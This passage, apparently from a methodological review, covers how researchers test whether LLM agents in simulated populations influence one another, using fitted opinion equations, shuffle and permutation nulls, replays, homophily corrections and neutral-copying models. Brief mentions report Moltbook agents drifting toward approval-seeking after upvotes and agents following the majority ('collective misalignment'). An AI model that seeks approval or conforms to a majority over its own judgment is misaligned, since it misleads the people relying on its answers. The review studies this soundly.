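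Larger populations showed a consistent pattern. Two communities started at opposite ends of the scale, and by the end of the discussion the distance between them had fallen to 38% to 55% of its original size, depending on the model. When Yang instructed the agents to show confirmation bias, the distance ended at 102% to 109% of its original size. The instruction mainly kept the communities where they were, though Yang calls this induced polarization.

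These results make backfire an unlikely explanation for a split that appears without special instructions. They don't rule out a drift to extremes, because agents can also become more extreme by agreeing with like-minded peers. The hostile-neighbor test covers only simple opinion-updating tasks, and group labels, insults or a longer history of conflict might produce a different response.

### Splitting each change into four parts

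Brockers and colleagues jointly estimated mutual influence, the pull toward a model's default opinion, and two other biases. They ran 25 dialogues for each combination of the two agents' starting opinions, which took five values between −2 and +2. In each dialogue, the agents discussed a topic for five rounds. The 12 topics ranged from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. The six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mixtral-8x7B and DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral with less alignment training.

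For agent $i$ talking to agent $j$, the expected change in opinion in one round is

$$\Delta x_i=\alpha\,(x_j-x_i)+\beta_{\text{topic}}(b-x_i)+\beta_{\text{agree}}(2-x_i)+\beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_{\text{first}}-x_i).$$

The interaction term moves the agent toward its partner's opinion. The topic term moves it toward $b$, an opinion estimated from the data for each topic and model. The agreement term moves it toward "strongly agree" whatever the statement is. The anchoring term applies only to the agent that speaks second and moves it toward the first speaker's original opinion. All four terms weaken over the rounds, each at its own rate.

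To separate topic bias from agreement, the researchers also asked about the negated statement, where $b$ changes sign but the agreement target stays at +2. To separate topic bias from interaction, they varied the starting opinions. If they had only used agents starting at −1 and +1, on a topic with a default of 0, each agent's partner would always hold the opposite opinion. The interaction term would then be $-2\alpha x_i$ and the topic term $-\beta_{\text{topic}}x_i$. An interaction strength of 0.1 alone would predict the same conversations as a topic strength of 0.2 alone, and no amount of data could distinguish them. With agents starting at 0 and +2, only interaction, of these two terms, would move the agent that starts at 0.

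The equation also allows for noise, which grows with the entropy of the agent's answers:

$$\sigma_i=\sigma_0+\varepsilon H_i.$$

An agent that spreads its probability over several answers, and so has high entropy, should change its opinion less predictably than one that is certain. This held for most models. The correlation between entropy and the variance of the next opinion change reached 0.95 for Qwen but was only 0.38 for Llama. The part of the variance that depended on entropy was about a tenth the size of the constant part, so most of the unexplained variation had some other source.

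When the researchers tested each term alone, topic bias explained the most for every model. Interaction came second for most models, and for GPT-4o-mini and Grok its estimated effect was at least as large as that of topic bias. But these two models also changed their opinions least, and Grok's agents ended about as far apart as they began. Brockers and colleagues acknowledge that interaction was a larger share of a small change. The result therefore may not mean that more capable models are more influenced by other agents.

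The other terms varied more. Agreement bias was comparable in size to the two main effects in Llama, slightly negative in Qwen, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Anchoring was negative in five of the six models, so the second speaker tended to move away from the first speaker's original opinion, but it predicted very little by itself. Most changes happened in the first round or two, so a 20-round average would hide much of the interaction.

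The strongest evidence that the topic term reflects the model's own opinion is that its estimated target shifted accordingly when researchers changed that opinion. They fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. Only the version trained on strong disagreement had a negative target, whereas ordinary models told to disagree still moved toward agreement. Fine-tuning also seemed to strengthen interaction, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

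Even so, the fitted target isn't always the opinion the model gives when asked alone. Llama mildly agreed that humans have free will, with a score of 0.86, but its fitted target on that topic was −1.99. This may be because Llama's agreement term already pulled toward +2, and a very negative target was needed to offset it. A target is worth interpreting only when the topic effect is strong. For Grok on climate change, the effect was so weak that the target could have been almost anywhere from −1.6 to +2.

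When Brockers and colleagues generated artificial dialogues with known strengths, their method recovered those strengths. This confirms that the method works if its equation is right, but not that the equation describes LLM agents. The equation's terms are linear, so a partner whose opinion is twice as far away has twice the effect. If agents instead stop listening to partners beyond some distance, that could look like weak interaction. Dialogues between two agents also leave out pressure from a majority, and Yang's results suggest that agents can respond very differently to a group than to one partner.

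### Fitting opinion models to networks

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* extends the fitting approach to populations of 30 agents. The agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control on random networks, with starting opinions that were evenly spread, polarized or skewed to one side. For each topic and model, the researchers fitted eight versions of the opinion equations to 24 runs and tested the predictions on eight other runs.

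The table gives three examples of the resulting errors, summed over the rounds. "Averaging" is the DeGroot model. The second version adds the agents' starting opinions and a pull toward a shared default, and the third keeps both additions but removes the neighbors' influence.

| Model and topic | Outcome predicted | Averaging only | Averaging, start and default | Start and default, no neighbors |
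|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | Mean | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| | Variance | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | Mean | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| | Variance | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | Mean | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| | Variance | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The default term reduced the error in the mean by up to 88%, while adding starting opinions alone made almost no difference. Removing the neighbors made the prediction only slightly worse, and even improved it slightly for Llama on vaccines. These results don't necessarily mean that the agents barely influenced one another.

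But the mean is a poor measure of influence. When agents average their opinions with their neighbors', the mean stays roughly the same, so a neighbor term can hardly improve predictions of it, however strongly the agents influence each other. Influence should show up in the variance, but in these examples the default term made predictions of variance slightly worse, and adding a neighbor term didn't help either. None of the fitted equations explains changes in variance particularly well, so the results are much better evidence for a pull toward the model's default opinion than against interaction.

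The fitted weights also vary a lot. For Llama agents discussing gun control, the weight was 0.004 on neighbors and 0.29 on the model's default opinion. For Gemma agents on the same topic, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.165 and 0.17. A general claim that the default opinion outweighs neighbors' influence would be wrong for at least that combination.

Some of the apparent pull may come from the measurements. A separate language model scored each post by comparing its text with statements for and against the claim. Before an agent's first post, the researchers instead scored the line of its prompt that stated its opinion. If prompts and posts receive systematically different scores, all agents will seem to move in the same direction when they start posting, and the default term will absorb that movement. The paper warns that the term may reflect the prompts and the scoring as well as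 the model's opinions.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler task. Agents on a square grid saw the yes-or-no states of their four neighbors and chose a state of their own. For each of three small open models, De Nobili fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=2(h+Jk),$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbors saying yes minus the number saying no, $J$ is the influence of each neighbor and $h$ is the model's own preference for "yes". Preference far outweighed influence in all three. Influence was strongest in Llama at the lowest temperature, with $J$ about 0.35 and $h$ about 2.8. Even there, an agent with four neighbors saying no would still say yes about 94% of the time.

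De Nobili also swapped the two words throughout the experiment. Llama and Phi-4-mini populations aligned on the opposite state, because they followed the word "yes" rather than the state it stood for. Since the prompt mentioned no topic, this preference resembles agreement bias more than an opinion. The experiment still shows that a population can align with almost no influence between its members. In that case, agreement among a hundred agents is little better evidence than the same answer from one agent asked a hundred times.

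Agents aren't always pulled toward the model's default opinion. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, the five agents without personas followed the averaging model, closely with DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 but much less closely with Mistral Large. A good fit is most convincing when the starting mean varies. If the five stances are balanced around neutral and the model's default is also neutral, averaging and the pull toward the default both lead to neutral. Repeating the test with mostly positive stances, and again with mostly negative ones, would distinguish the two.

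## Shuffling partners, messages and timelines

Suppose an agent reads a message in favor of subsidies and then becomes more favorable itself. It may have been heading that way already. To check, researchers can shuffle the records after a run to pair the agent with another agent's message, then see whether its change fits that message just as well. This takes almost no computation. They can also rerun the simulation with randomly drawn partners or with messages saved from another run. This takes as much computation as the original run, but it changes what the agents actually read.

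Comparing the real records with shuffled ones can show that an agent's changes match what it read more closely than chance would produce. It can show that reading caused the changes only if the experimenter assigned partners at random.

### What each shuffle keeps and breaks

| Shuffle | Keeps | Breaks | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner identity: who met whom in a round | Every agent's opinions and changes | The link between an agent and the partner it met | Agents move toward the partners they meet |
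| Message content: which message each reply answered | The full set of messages and replies | The match between a message and its reply | Replies depend on what the message contained |
| Feedback: which post earned which score | The posts, their order and the set of scores | The link between a post and its score | Agents write more of what earned high scores |
| Time order: when each opinion or post appeared | The set of opinions or posts | Trends and delays | Opinions change in a consistent direction, or one agent's changes follow another's |
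| Network ties: who is connected to whom | Each agent's number of connections | The choice of connections | The network is more divided than the connection counts imply |

Partner shuffles don't change each agent's own path, so they retain any pull toward the model's default opinion. Shuffling an agent's answers across rounds destroys its own drift as well as its timing relative to others, so even an isolated agent with a steady drift would differ from this null. Shifting each agent's whole series by a random number of rounds instead preserves most of its path.

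### The permutation test

1. Choose a measure before looking at the results, such as how much closer each agent moved to its partner's opinion.
2. Compute its average in the real data.
3. Reassign the partners at random, following the same rules as the experiment. If partners changed every round, shuffle within each round. If agents kept the same neighbors throughout, shuffle the neighborhoods once for the whole run.
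4. Recompute the average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, perhaps 999 times, and compute the p-value in the same way as for the resampling null:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles at least as extreme}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

The added 1s include the real arrangement in the count, since it is as likely as any other if partners have no influence. Without them, the p-value could be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

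In this invented example, each of five agents reads a message from a different writer, assigned at random.

| Reader | Opinion before | Opinion after | Writer's opinion | Moved closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| B | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | +0.5 | +2 | 0.5 |
| D | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| E | +2 | +1 | 0 | 1.0 |

On average, the readers moved 0.8 points closer to their writers. There are 120 ways to assign the five writers to the five readers, few enough to check them all. Five of the other 119 assignments also give an average of 0.8, and none gives more, so the p-value is (1 + 5)/(1 + 119) = 0.05.

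The average over all 120 assignments is 0.2 rather than 0 because readers A and E started at the ends of the scale and moved inward, which brought them closer to almost any writer. Comparing the 0.8 with 0 would attribute this movement to the messages too. Subtracting the shuffled-partner average removes it and leaves 0.6 points that depend on who read whom.

### When everyone hears everyone

The partner shuffle cannot detect influence in a fully connected population. In the electric-vehicle experiment, for example, every agent read the whole group's statements, so reassigning who heard whom leaves the data unchanged. All 999 shuffles tie with the real result, and the p-value is 1,000/1,000, or 1, however closely the agents copy one another. The test is also less sensitive in dense networks, where most agents read nearly the same messages, and in populations that already agree, where partners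 hold similar opinions.

If every run uses the same ten personas and starting opinions, a researcher can shuffle agents between runs, building a scrambled population from agent 1 of one run, agent 2 of another, and so on. This keeps what each persona typically does but separates the agents that talked to one another. In the earlier example, where half the runs end unanimously at +2 and half at −2, the real populations have a dispersion of 0, while the scrambled ones have a dispersion close to 2. Agents in the same run must have affected one another, or at least shared something that varied between runs.

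But if discussion brings every run to the same opinion, the scrambled populations agree too, and this test also detects no effect. Detecting an effect that is the same in every run requires a comparison with a population whose agents have no contact.

### Agents that choose like-minded partners

Partner shuffles can also suggest influence where there is none. For example, ten agents might all start neutral, with a line in each persona that makes five of them drift toward support and the other five toward opposition, whatever they read. If each agent chooses a partner with the same line, every agent moves in the same direction as its partner. With a random partner, this would happen only four times in nine. Real partners therefore move in the same direction much more often than shuffled ones, even though no agent has influenced another.

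Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, can look like influence. A person's past behavior is evidence of their hidden traits. Because friends tend to be similar, it is also evidence of a friend's traits, which affect that friend's later behavior. One person's past behavior therefore predicts the other's future behavior even when neither affects the other.

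They demonstrated this with simulated networks of 400 people in which friends had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait that affected both their friendships and how their behavior changed over time. In 4,010 of 5,000 simulations, a regression gave a negative coefficient for the friend's earlier behavior. If the coefficient reflected only noise, it would be negative about half the time.

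The simulations also undermined an argument based on one-sided friendships. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann, influence should flow mainly from Bob to Ann, so a stronger association in that direction had seemed like good evidence of influence. But the association was stronger in that direction in about 77% of runs, even though the simulations included no influence.

Adjusting for the hidden trait would solve the problem, but the researcher has to know what it is. This is easier in LLM simulations because the researcher has every agent's full prompt and can shuffle partners only among agents with similar personas. Still, the model may associate a persona's occupation or hometown with an opinion in ways the researcher hasn't thought of.

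Shalizi and Thomas also outline a test that does not use the observed ties. It repeatedly splits the population into random halves and checks whether one half's past helps predict the other half's future. They warn that the test may have very little power.

Assigning partners at random is simpler. A partner's persona then carries no information about the agent's own, so a systematic tendency to move toward assigned partners must come from contact. In the electric-vehicle runs where agents chose their peers, the choice could depend on their personas, so shuffling those ties afterwards couldn't establish influence.

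### Running the simulation again

An experimenter can also change the rule for who reads whom. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reruns an earlier echo-chamber simulation under three rules. Agents saw neighbors with similar opinions, neighbors with opposing opinions, or neighbors selected without regard to opinion. Final polarization was much lower with opposing neighbors than with similar ones. Since the experimenter set the rule, homophily can't explain the difference. However, agents read messages under all three rules, so the comparison measures the effect of whom they read but not the effect of reading messages at all.

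Replaying messages separates the effect of reading from the effect of conversation. The experimenter saves all messages from one run and shows them, in the same rounds, to new agents with the same personas. These agents read and write as usual, but no other agent reads what they write. The replay keeps the content, length and timing of the original messages, but partners cannot respond to the new agents.

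Suppose dispersion ends at 0.20 in live populations, 0.22 in replay populations, and 0.40 in populations without contact. The interaction effect is −0.20. Reading alone accounts for −0.18 of this, and the partners' responses account for the other −0.02. A researcher who compared only the live and replay runs might conclude that interaction hardly mattered, even though the replayed messages nearly halved the dispersion.

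Replays can also test whether the content of messages matters. The experimenter randomly gives some agents the messages from a run that ended in support and others the messages from a run that ended in opposition. The difference between the two groups' final opinions measures how much the content moved them. The model's pull toward its default opinion and the effect of a long prompt largely cancel out because they affect both groups. The test works even when every agent reads every message.

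The main weakness is that saved messages can sound odd in a new conversation. A message may answer an argument that nobody made this time, and an agent that asks a question won't get a reply. Using the same personas reduces the mismatch but can't remove it.

### Looking coordinated without exchanging messages

Agents can move together simply because they receive the same information. Riedl (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of the guesses must match a hidden target. The agents don't exchange messages, see one another's guesses, or know the size of the group. After each round, they all learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

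Suppose the target is 183 and ten agents all search by halving the remaining range. They guess 25 each, for a sum of 250, and learn that it was too high. They then guess 12 (too low), 18 (too low), 21 (too high) and 19 (too high). Their guesses rise and fall in unison, although each agent is only following the shared feedback. They can't reach 183 while they all guess the same number, since ten 18s make 180 and ten 19s make 190. They would reach it if seven guessed 18 and three guessed 19.

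Agents also interact indirectly through the shared feedback, because every guess affects the sum and can therefore change what they all receive next. Replaying feedback from another group would remove this interaction. Any remaining unison would come from agents reacting to the same signal in the same way.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. The agents had a plain prompt, a persona, or a persona with an instruction to consider what others might guess. The main measure splits the information that two agents' current guesses, $X_i$ and $X_j$, give about the pair's next guesses, $T_{ij}$:

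$$I(\{X_i,X_j\};T_{ij})=U_i+U_j+R_{ij}+S_{ij}.$$

Each $U$ term is the information that only one of the two agents provides, and $R$ is the information that both provide. $S$ is synergy, the information available only from the two guesses together. Small samples inflate this measure too, so it needs a null model.

The guesses can be arranged in a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. The row shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round. It keeps the sum and the feedback but breaks the link between each agent and its guesses, so it tests whether particular agents have lasting roles, such as always guessing low. The second shuffle shifts each agent's column in time. This breaks the alignment between agents while keeping each agent's own pattern, so it tests whether their guesses fit together from round to round.

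Beating the time-shift null doesn't prove that agents interact. The ten agents in the example would easily beat it, because shifting their columns removes the alignment that the shared feedback created. The paper's appendix describes another time shuffle, which moves blocks of rounds for all agents together. This shuffle keeps the agents aligned within each round, so beating it is weaker evidence that they are aligned with one another.

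Each guess depends on the one before, and a shuffle that scatters the rounds also destroys this autocorrelation, so the null is rejected too easily. Riedl guarded against this by keeping rounds together in blocks of two, subtracting each agent's linear trend, and subtracting the behavior of naive agents that always search by halving. These naive agents solve the game only when the target divides evenly by the group size.

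When Riedl sorted guesses into two levels, high and low, pairwise synergy exceeded its level in the shuffled data in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups, and 18% of groups told to think about others. With three levels, the result depended on the baseline. The table shows the p-values for synergy above the null.

| Behavior subtracted first | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
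|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Naive halving | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and attributes the 0.991 to low statistical power. That is reasonable, because halving a range doesn't produce a straight-line trend. But the two baselines pick out opposite conditions, so the evidence that thinking about others creates synergy depends heavily on which baseline is used.

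A second measure tests whether the group's error predicts its own future values better than the individual guesses do. About 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value was below $10^{-16}$. These two results are hard to reconcile. A separate test found that the typical score was above its null in all three conditions.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the findings as holding up under various checks, including the naive-agent baseline. That is true of the measure based on group error, but not of three-level synergy in the plain and persona groups.

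### Feedback and replies on Moltbook

Moltbook is a site similar to Reddit on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Researchers can only observe it, so they depend on shuffled records. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a powerful influence that the agents share, an instruction file they fetch from the site about every 30 minutes. When the site redesigned this file, daily posts fell by half. A researcher might mistake the effect of such an update for contagion, because thousands of agents change at once.

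*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used two baselines on data from the site's early weeks. To test the effect of feedback, the researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten, and checked whether the next window moved closer in meaning to the highest-scoring 30% of posts and away from the lowest-scoring 30%. They then shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation. The observed distribution was centered on zero and almost completely overlapped the shuffled one.

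To test whether interaction influenced agents, Li, Li and Zhou compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, using windows of, for example, 20 posts. Influence should have made the later posts more similar to the post the agent had commented on. The baseline used random posts from the same day to account for topics the whole site was discussing. The changes in similarity were again centered near zero for both the commented-on and random posts, and the two distributions largely overlapped. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents interact without influencing one another.

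The results are good evidence against a large, lasting effect on what agents post about, but they don't rule out a small one. If influence moved the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, two bell curves would still overlap by 96%. With 10,000 events in each group, that shift would be about seven standard errors from zero, so comparing the averages is much more sensitive than comparing the curves.

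The feedback test may also have had too little variation in scores to detect an effect. In a larger Moltbook dataset, the median post had a score of 0, and an agent can't learn from the difference between its "best" and "worst" posts if their scores are the same. In the comment test, agents may comment when a post happens to match their current interests and then move on to other topics. This would hide some influence, whereas homophily would exaggerate it. Comparing with random posts doesn't correct for this because the agent didn't choose them. Both tests measure similarity of text, so they might barely detect an agent switching sides on the same topic.

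Other Moltbook studies have reported influence, mostly over shorter periods or on different behavior. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts led to more conflict later in the thread. It could detect changes in how often agents post, which the content tests ignored. But busy periods also bring more chances for upvotes, and a contentious topic can make both early and later posts hostile without any contagion. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also describes weak interaction between agents, yet links upvotes to a drift toward approval-seeking.

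In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that 29.7% of replies to negative posts or comments were negative. The share fell to 19.6% when they shuffled the sentiment labels among replies, and to 19.7% when they shuffled which message each reply answered. A reply's sentiment therefore depends on the message it answers, but a test of an agent's next 20 posts could easily miss such a brief effect.

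The effect may come only from a shared subject, since a complaint about a software bug and a helpful answer to it are both likely to contain negative words. Shuffling replies only among threads on the same subject would be a fairer test. There was also little sign that negativity lasted. The sentiment of posts correlated at 0.55 with that of comments on the same day and at 0.54 with that of comments the next day. Shuffling the order of the days gave no evidence of a stronger delayed effect.

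Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, show that a time shuffle can reject its null for a reason other than influence. They measured whether posts within each of 42 Moltbook forums became more alike over 18 weeks. In 22 forums, the real trend exceeded the trends in all 1,000 datasets with shuffled timestamps. But none of those forums showed significant convergence when the analysis included only agents active for at least ten weeks.

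The membership had changed instead. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to their chosen forum and 0.34 to a random other forum, and agents who fitted in stayed slightly longer. The timestamp shuffle had correctly detected a trend, but it couldn't distinguish changes in agents' language from changes in membership. Some forums had too few long-term members to test, so agents may still have adapted a little.

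### Correcting polarization scores for networks

Researchers who can't measure opinions often measure how sharply a network divides into two camps. The number of connections each agent has affects this measure, so a fair null model must preserve it. One way is to repeatedly pick two connections, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Each agent keeps the same number of connections, and after many swaps the choice of partners is random. A network randomized this way follows the configuration model.

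*Separating Polarization from Noise* defines the corrected score as the observed score $\Phi(G)$ minus the average score of the randomized networks:

$$\hat{\Phi}(G)=\Phi(G)-\langle\Phi(G_{\mathrm{CM}})\rangle.$$

A second version divides this difference by the standard deviation of the randomized scores. In both versions, the researcher must search for the two camps again in every randomized network, because the search algorithm can find convincing camps in pure noise and the correction has to include that error.

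The paper uses random walks to score two Twitter networks. The score is high when a walk along randomly chosen ties tends to stay in the same camp.

| Network | Observed | Randomized average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British leaders' debate | 0.57 | 0.27 | +0.30 |
| Finnish transgender-law hashtag | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

The Finnish network looks more polarized before the correction, but afterward it is slightly less divided than expected by chance. Researchers had labeled each of the paper's 203 networks as polarized or not, and the correction improved the eight scores' ability to distinguish the two groups by 38% to 220%.

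Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, applied the same correction to simulated discussions of gun control and abortion. In each round, each of the 50 agents connected to the five peers whose opinions were closest to its own starting stance. With only LLM agents, the network's score for division into communities exceeded its randomized average by 0.24 for gun control and 0.19 for abortion, or about 23 and 18 standard deviations.

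This decisively rejects the idea that connection counts alone produced the communities, but it isn't evidence of influence, because the connection rule sorts agents by opinion. Jiang and colleagues attribute the echo chambers to that rule. The LLM agents' opinions on gun control also varied less than those of agents following a numerical formula (variance of 0.26 compared with 0.62).

Echo-chamber scores can change even when the agents' stances don't. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* includes a simulation in which 100 agents with fixed stances discuss AI regulation. The paper varies features such as feed length and the agents' memory, and measures how much agents with similar stances interact. Because the agents can't persuade each other, any differences must come from the simulation's design or from chance.

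## Agents that copy one another's random choices: interaction without persuasion

Suppose 24 agents each have to name an object with one of three made-up words, and none of them prefers any of the words. If they don't see one another's picks, all 24 will pick the same word about once in 94 billion tries. If they do, the population can settle on a single word, and a different word may win in the next run. A no-interaction control would correctly rule out isolated sampling noise, because the agents would almost never agree without contact. But the agents did not persuade one another, since none of them argued for a word and no word was better than the others.

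Sampling noise and interaction can act together to cause polarization. One agent picks a word at random, a second reads it and becomes slightly more likely to use it, and a third may then see either of them use it. The appropriate null model is neutral copying, in which agents learn from one another's random outputs but no option is favored.

### A model of neutral copying

Tanaka formalized neutral copying in March 2026 as Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent $i$ has a list of probabilities $x_i$, one for each of $K$ labels. Each step works as follows:

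1. Pick a speaker $S$ and a listener $L$ at random from the $N$ agents.
2. The speaker draws one label from its own probabilities. The message $y$ is a list with a 1 for that label and 0 for the others.
3. The listener moves part of the way toward the message, and no other agent changes:

$$x_L'=(1-\alpha)\,x_L+\alpha\,y.$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one message shifts the listener's label probabilities. If three labels start out equally likely and $\alpha=0.2$, hearing the second label changes the listener's probabilities to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27.

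Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' probabilities for each label and summing the squares of those averages, $U=\sum_k \bar{x}_k^2$. This "polarization" starts at $1/K$ if all labels are equally likely and reaches 1 when every agent uses the same label. A population split evenly into two camps that each use a different label scores only 0.5.

One message changes the population's average by $(\alpha/N)(y-x_L)$, which changes $U$ by

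$$\Delta U=\frac{2\alpha}{N}\,\bar{x}\cdot(y-x_L)+\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\,\lVert y-x_L\rVert^2.$$

The first term is as likely to help as to hurt and averages out at zero, because speakers and listeners come from the same population. The second term is a square, so it can't be negative. From a start where every agent gives every label the same probability, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta U]=\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

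Chance also inflates the absolute group mean of isolated agents, since errors in either direction count as extremity. But isolated agents always draw from the same distribution. When agents copy one another, each draw shifts the distribution for the next, so the errors accumulate.

With 24 agents, three labels and $\alpha=0.2$, the rise is only about 0.00005 per step. If the agents stay similar to one another, $U$ follows the approximate curve

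$$U(t)\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)e^{-\alpha^2t/N^2},$$

which reaches 0.9 after roughly 27,000 steps, or about 1,100 messages received per agent. Because the time grows with the square of the population, 48 agents would need about 109,000 steps.

This result depends on sampling. If speakers sent their full lists of probabilities, agents with identical lists would have nothing to learn from one another, and the population would stay at its starting point. Sending $m$ independent draws per message divides the expected rise by $m$.

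### From luck to a slight preference

Real labels are rarely perfectly neutral. Tanaka adds a small bias $h$ that multiplies the odds of drawing one of two labels by $e^h$. Starting from an even split, the chance that the favored label wins is approximately

$$P\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}.$$

A bias of 0.01 raises the probability of a label from 50% to 50.25%. With one label per message and $\alpha=0.2$, the favored label wins about 60% of runs with 8 agents, 98% with 80, and nearly all with 800. Larger populations average out more of the random variation. A higher adaptation rate makes the favored label win less often, because each random draw counts for more.

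A preference this small is almost impossible to detect by questioning agents in isolation. About 160,000 answers are needed for a share of 50.25% to differ from 50% by two standard errors. Such a test can therefore find no preference in a model even when large populations of its agents nearly always choose the same label.

Tanaka saw this pattern in GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Populations of 8 agents varied from run to run, while populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

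### What the winners reveal

Running many populations and counting how often each label wins tests whether copying is neutral. If it is, and all $K$ labels start equally common, each should win about one run in $K$. With two labels and 30 runs, a given label should win between 10 and 20 times in about 96% of such experiments, so 21 wins would be evidence of a bias.

Thirty runs can easily miss a weak preference, though. An 80% chance of detecting a preference for a label that wins 60% of the time requires about 190 runs. Repeating the experiment with larger populations may take less compute, since a real bias should make the winner more predictable as the population grows.

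Copying may not be neutral even if each label wins equally often across runs. If agents favor whichever label is ahead, a small early lead grows, but labels that start with equal shares are equally likely to get that lead. Starting the labels with unequal shares can distinguish the two processes. Under neutral copying, a label's expected share never changes, so a label that starts with 60% of the population should win 60% of runs, whatever the population's size. If agents favor the majority, that label should win more than 60% of runs, and nearly all of them in a large population.

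### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the model on populations of 2 to 32 agents, using three made-up labels of five characters each. Agents received no reward for matching. Each prompt listed up to ten labels that the agent had recently received, and the software shuffled the options every time. Questions that measured agreement were never added to an agent's memory.

Both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the predicted scaling. The early rise in $U$ per step fell roughly as $1/N^2$, and the number of steps to reach 0.9 grew roughly as $N^2$. A single value of $\alpha$ for each model fitted the curves at different population sizes. In a separate experiment with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, the rate of early agreement fell roughly as $1/m$ with longer messages.

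The scaling is evidence against simple majority-following. If agents adopted the majority choice more often than its share of the population, the time to agreement should grow roughly as $N\log N$, a 20-fold increase from 4 to 32 agents, compared with 64-fold for neutral copying.

But the tests had only five runs per population size, and the measurements were biased. Tanaka estimated $U$ from one answer per agent, so a pair of agents that had learned nothing would still score 1 a third of the time. This makes the smallest populations seem to agree sooner than they do. The runs also stopped after 30 steps per agent, and the timings include only runs that were above 0.9 at the end, which leaves out the slowest populations.

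Runs with 24 agents were limited to 720 steps. In that time, an adaptation rate of 0.2 would have raised $U$ only from 0.33 to 0.37. The 24-agent populations that agreed before the limit must have responded to each message far more strongly or given extra weight to the majority, and the fitted $\alpha$ could reflect either. Five runs are also too few to test whether three labels win equally often. So the experiments support the predicted effect of population size better than strict neutrality.

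### Copying and conformity

Other experiments suggest that some LLM agents do more than copy in proportion to what they see. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how an agent's chance of choosing an option changes with the group's support for it. Neutral copying would give a straight line, with 60% support producing a 60% chance, but the paper fits an S-shaped curve with a majority force and a bias toward one option. For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority force stayed stable or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink.

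The S-shape matters only when the curve is steep, since a shallow curve is almost straight in the middle. A steep curve turns a narrow majority into a large one even if no agent prefers the option itself. The agents still interact without arguing, but this isn't neutral copying.

Temperature doesn't control the amount of copying noise in a simple way either. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), 150 agents each kept a list of words. The listener answered yes or no to adding a word that another agent proposed. If it said yes, both agents discarded all their other words. If it said no, it still added the word if it was new.

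Higher temperatures slowed agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, mainly because listeners more often replaced their word lists with unfamiliar words. Temperature made little difference to Mistral 7B. Phi-3 14B was slowest at the lowest temperature, where agents accumulated about 34 words each and failed to agree within 175,000 steps. At the highest temperature, their lists shrank to about one word within roughly 10,000 steps. Raising the temperature to increase random drift may therefore slow agreement in one model and speed it up in another.

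### Collective bias without individual bias

Neutral copying is also a baseline for better-known naming-game experiments, which reward agents for matching. Two randomly paired agents choose a label at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the labels match and lose 50 if they don't, and each sees its own history when it next chooses. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) summarize their original experiment, in which populations agreed on a label and chose some labels more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. They call this collective bias.

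One possible explanation is a preference too small to detect in agents tested alone, which the population amplifies. Another is a preference that appears only after certain histories. An agent may be indifferent between A and B before its first interaction, but after a mismatch be more likely to switch from B to A than from A to B. Questioning agents with empty memories can't reveal such a preference, however many answers the researcher collects.

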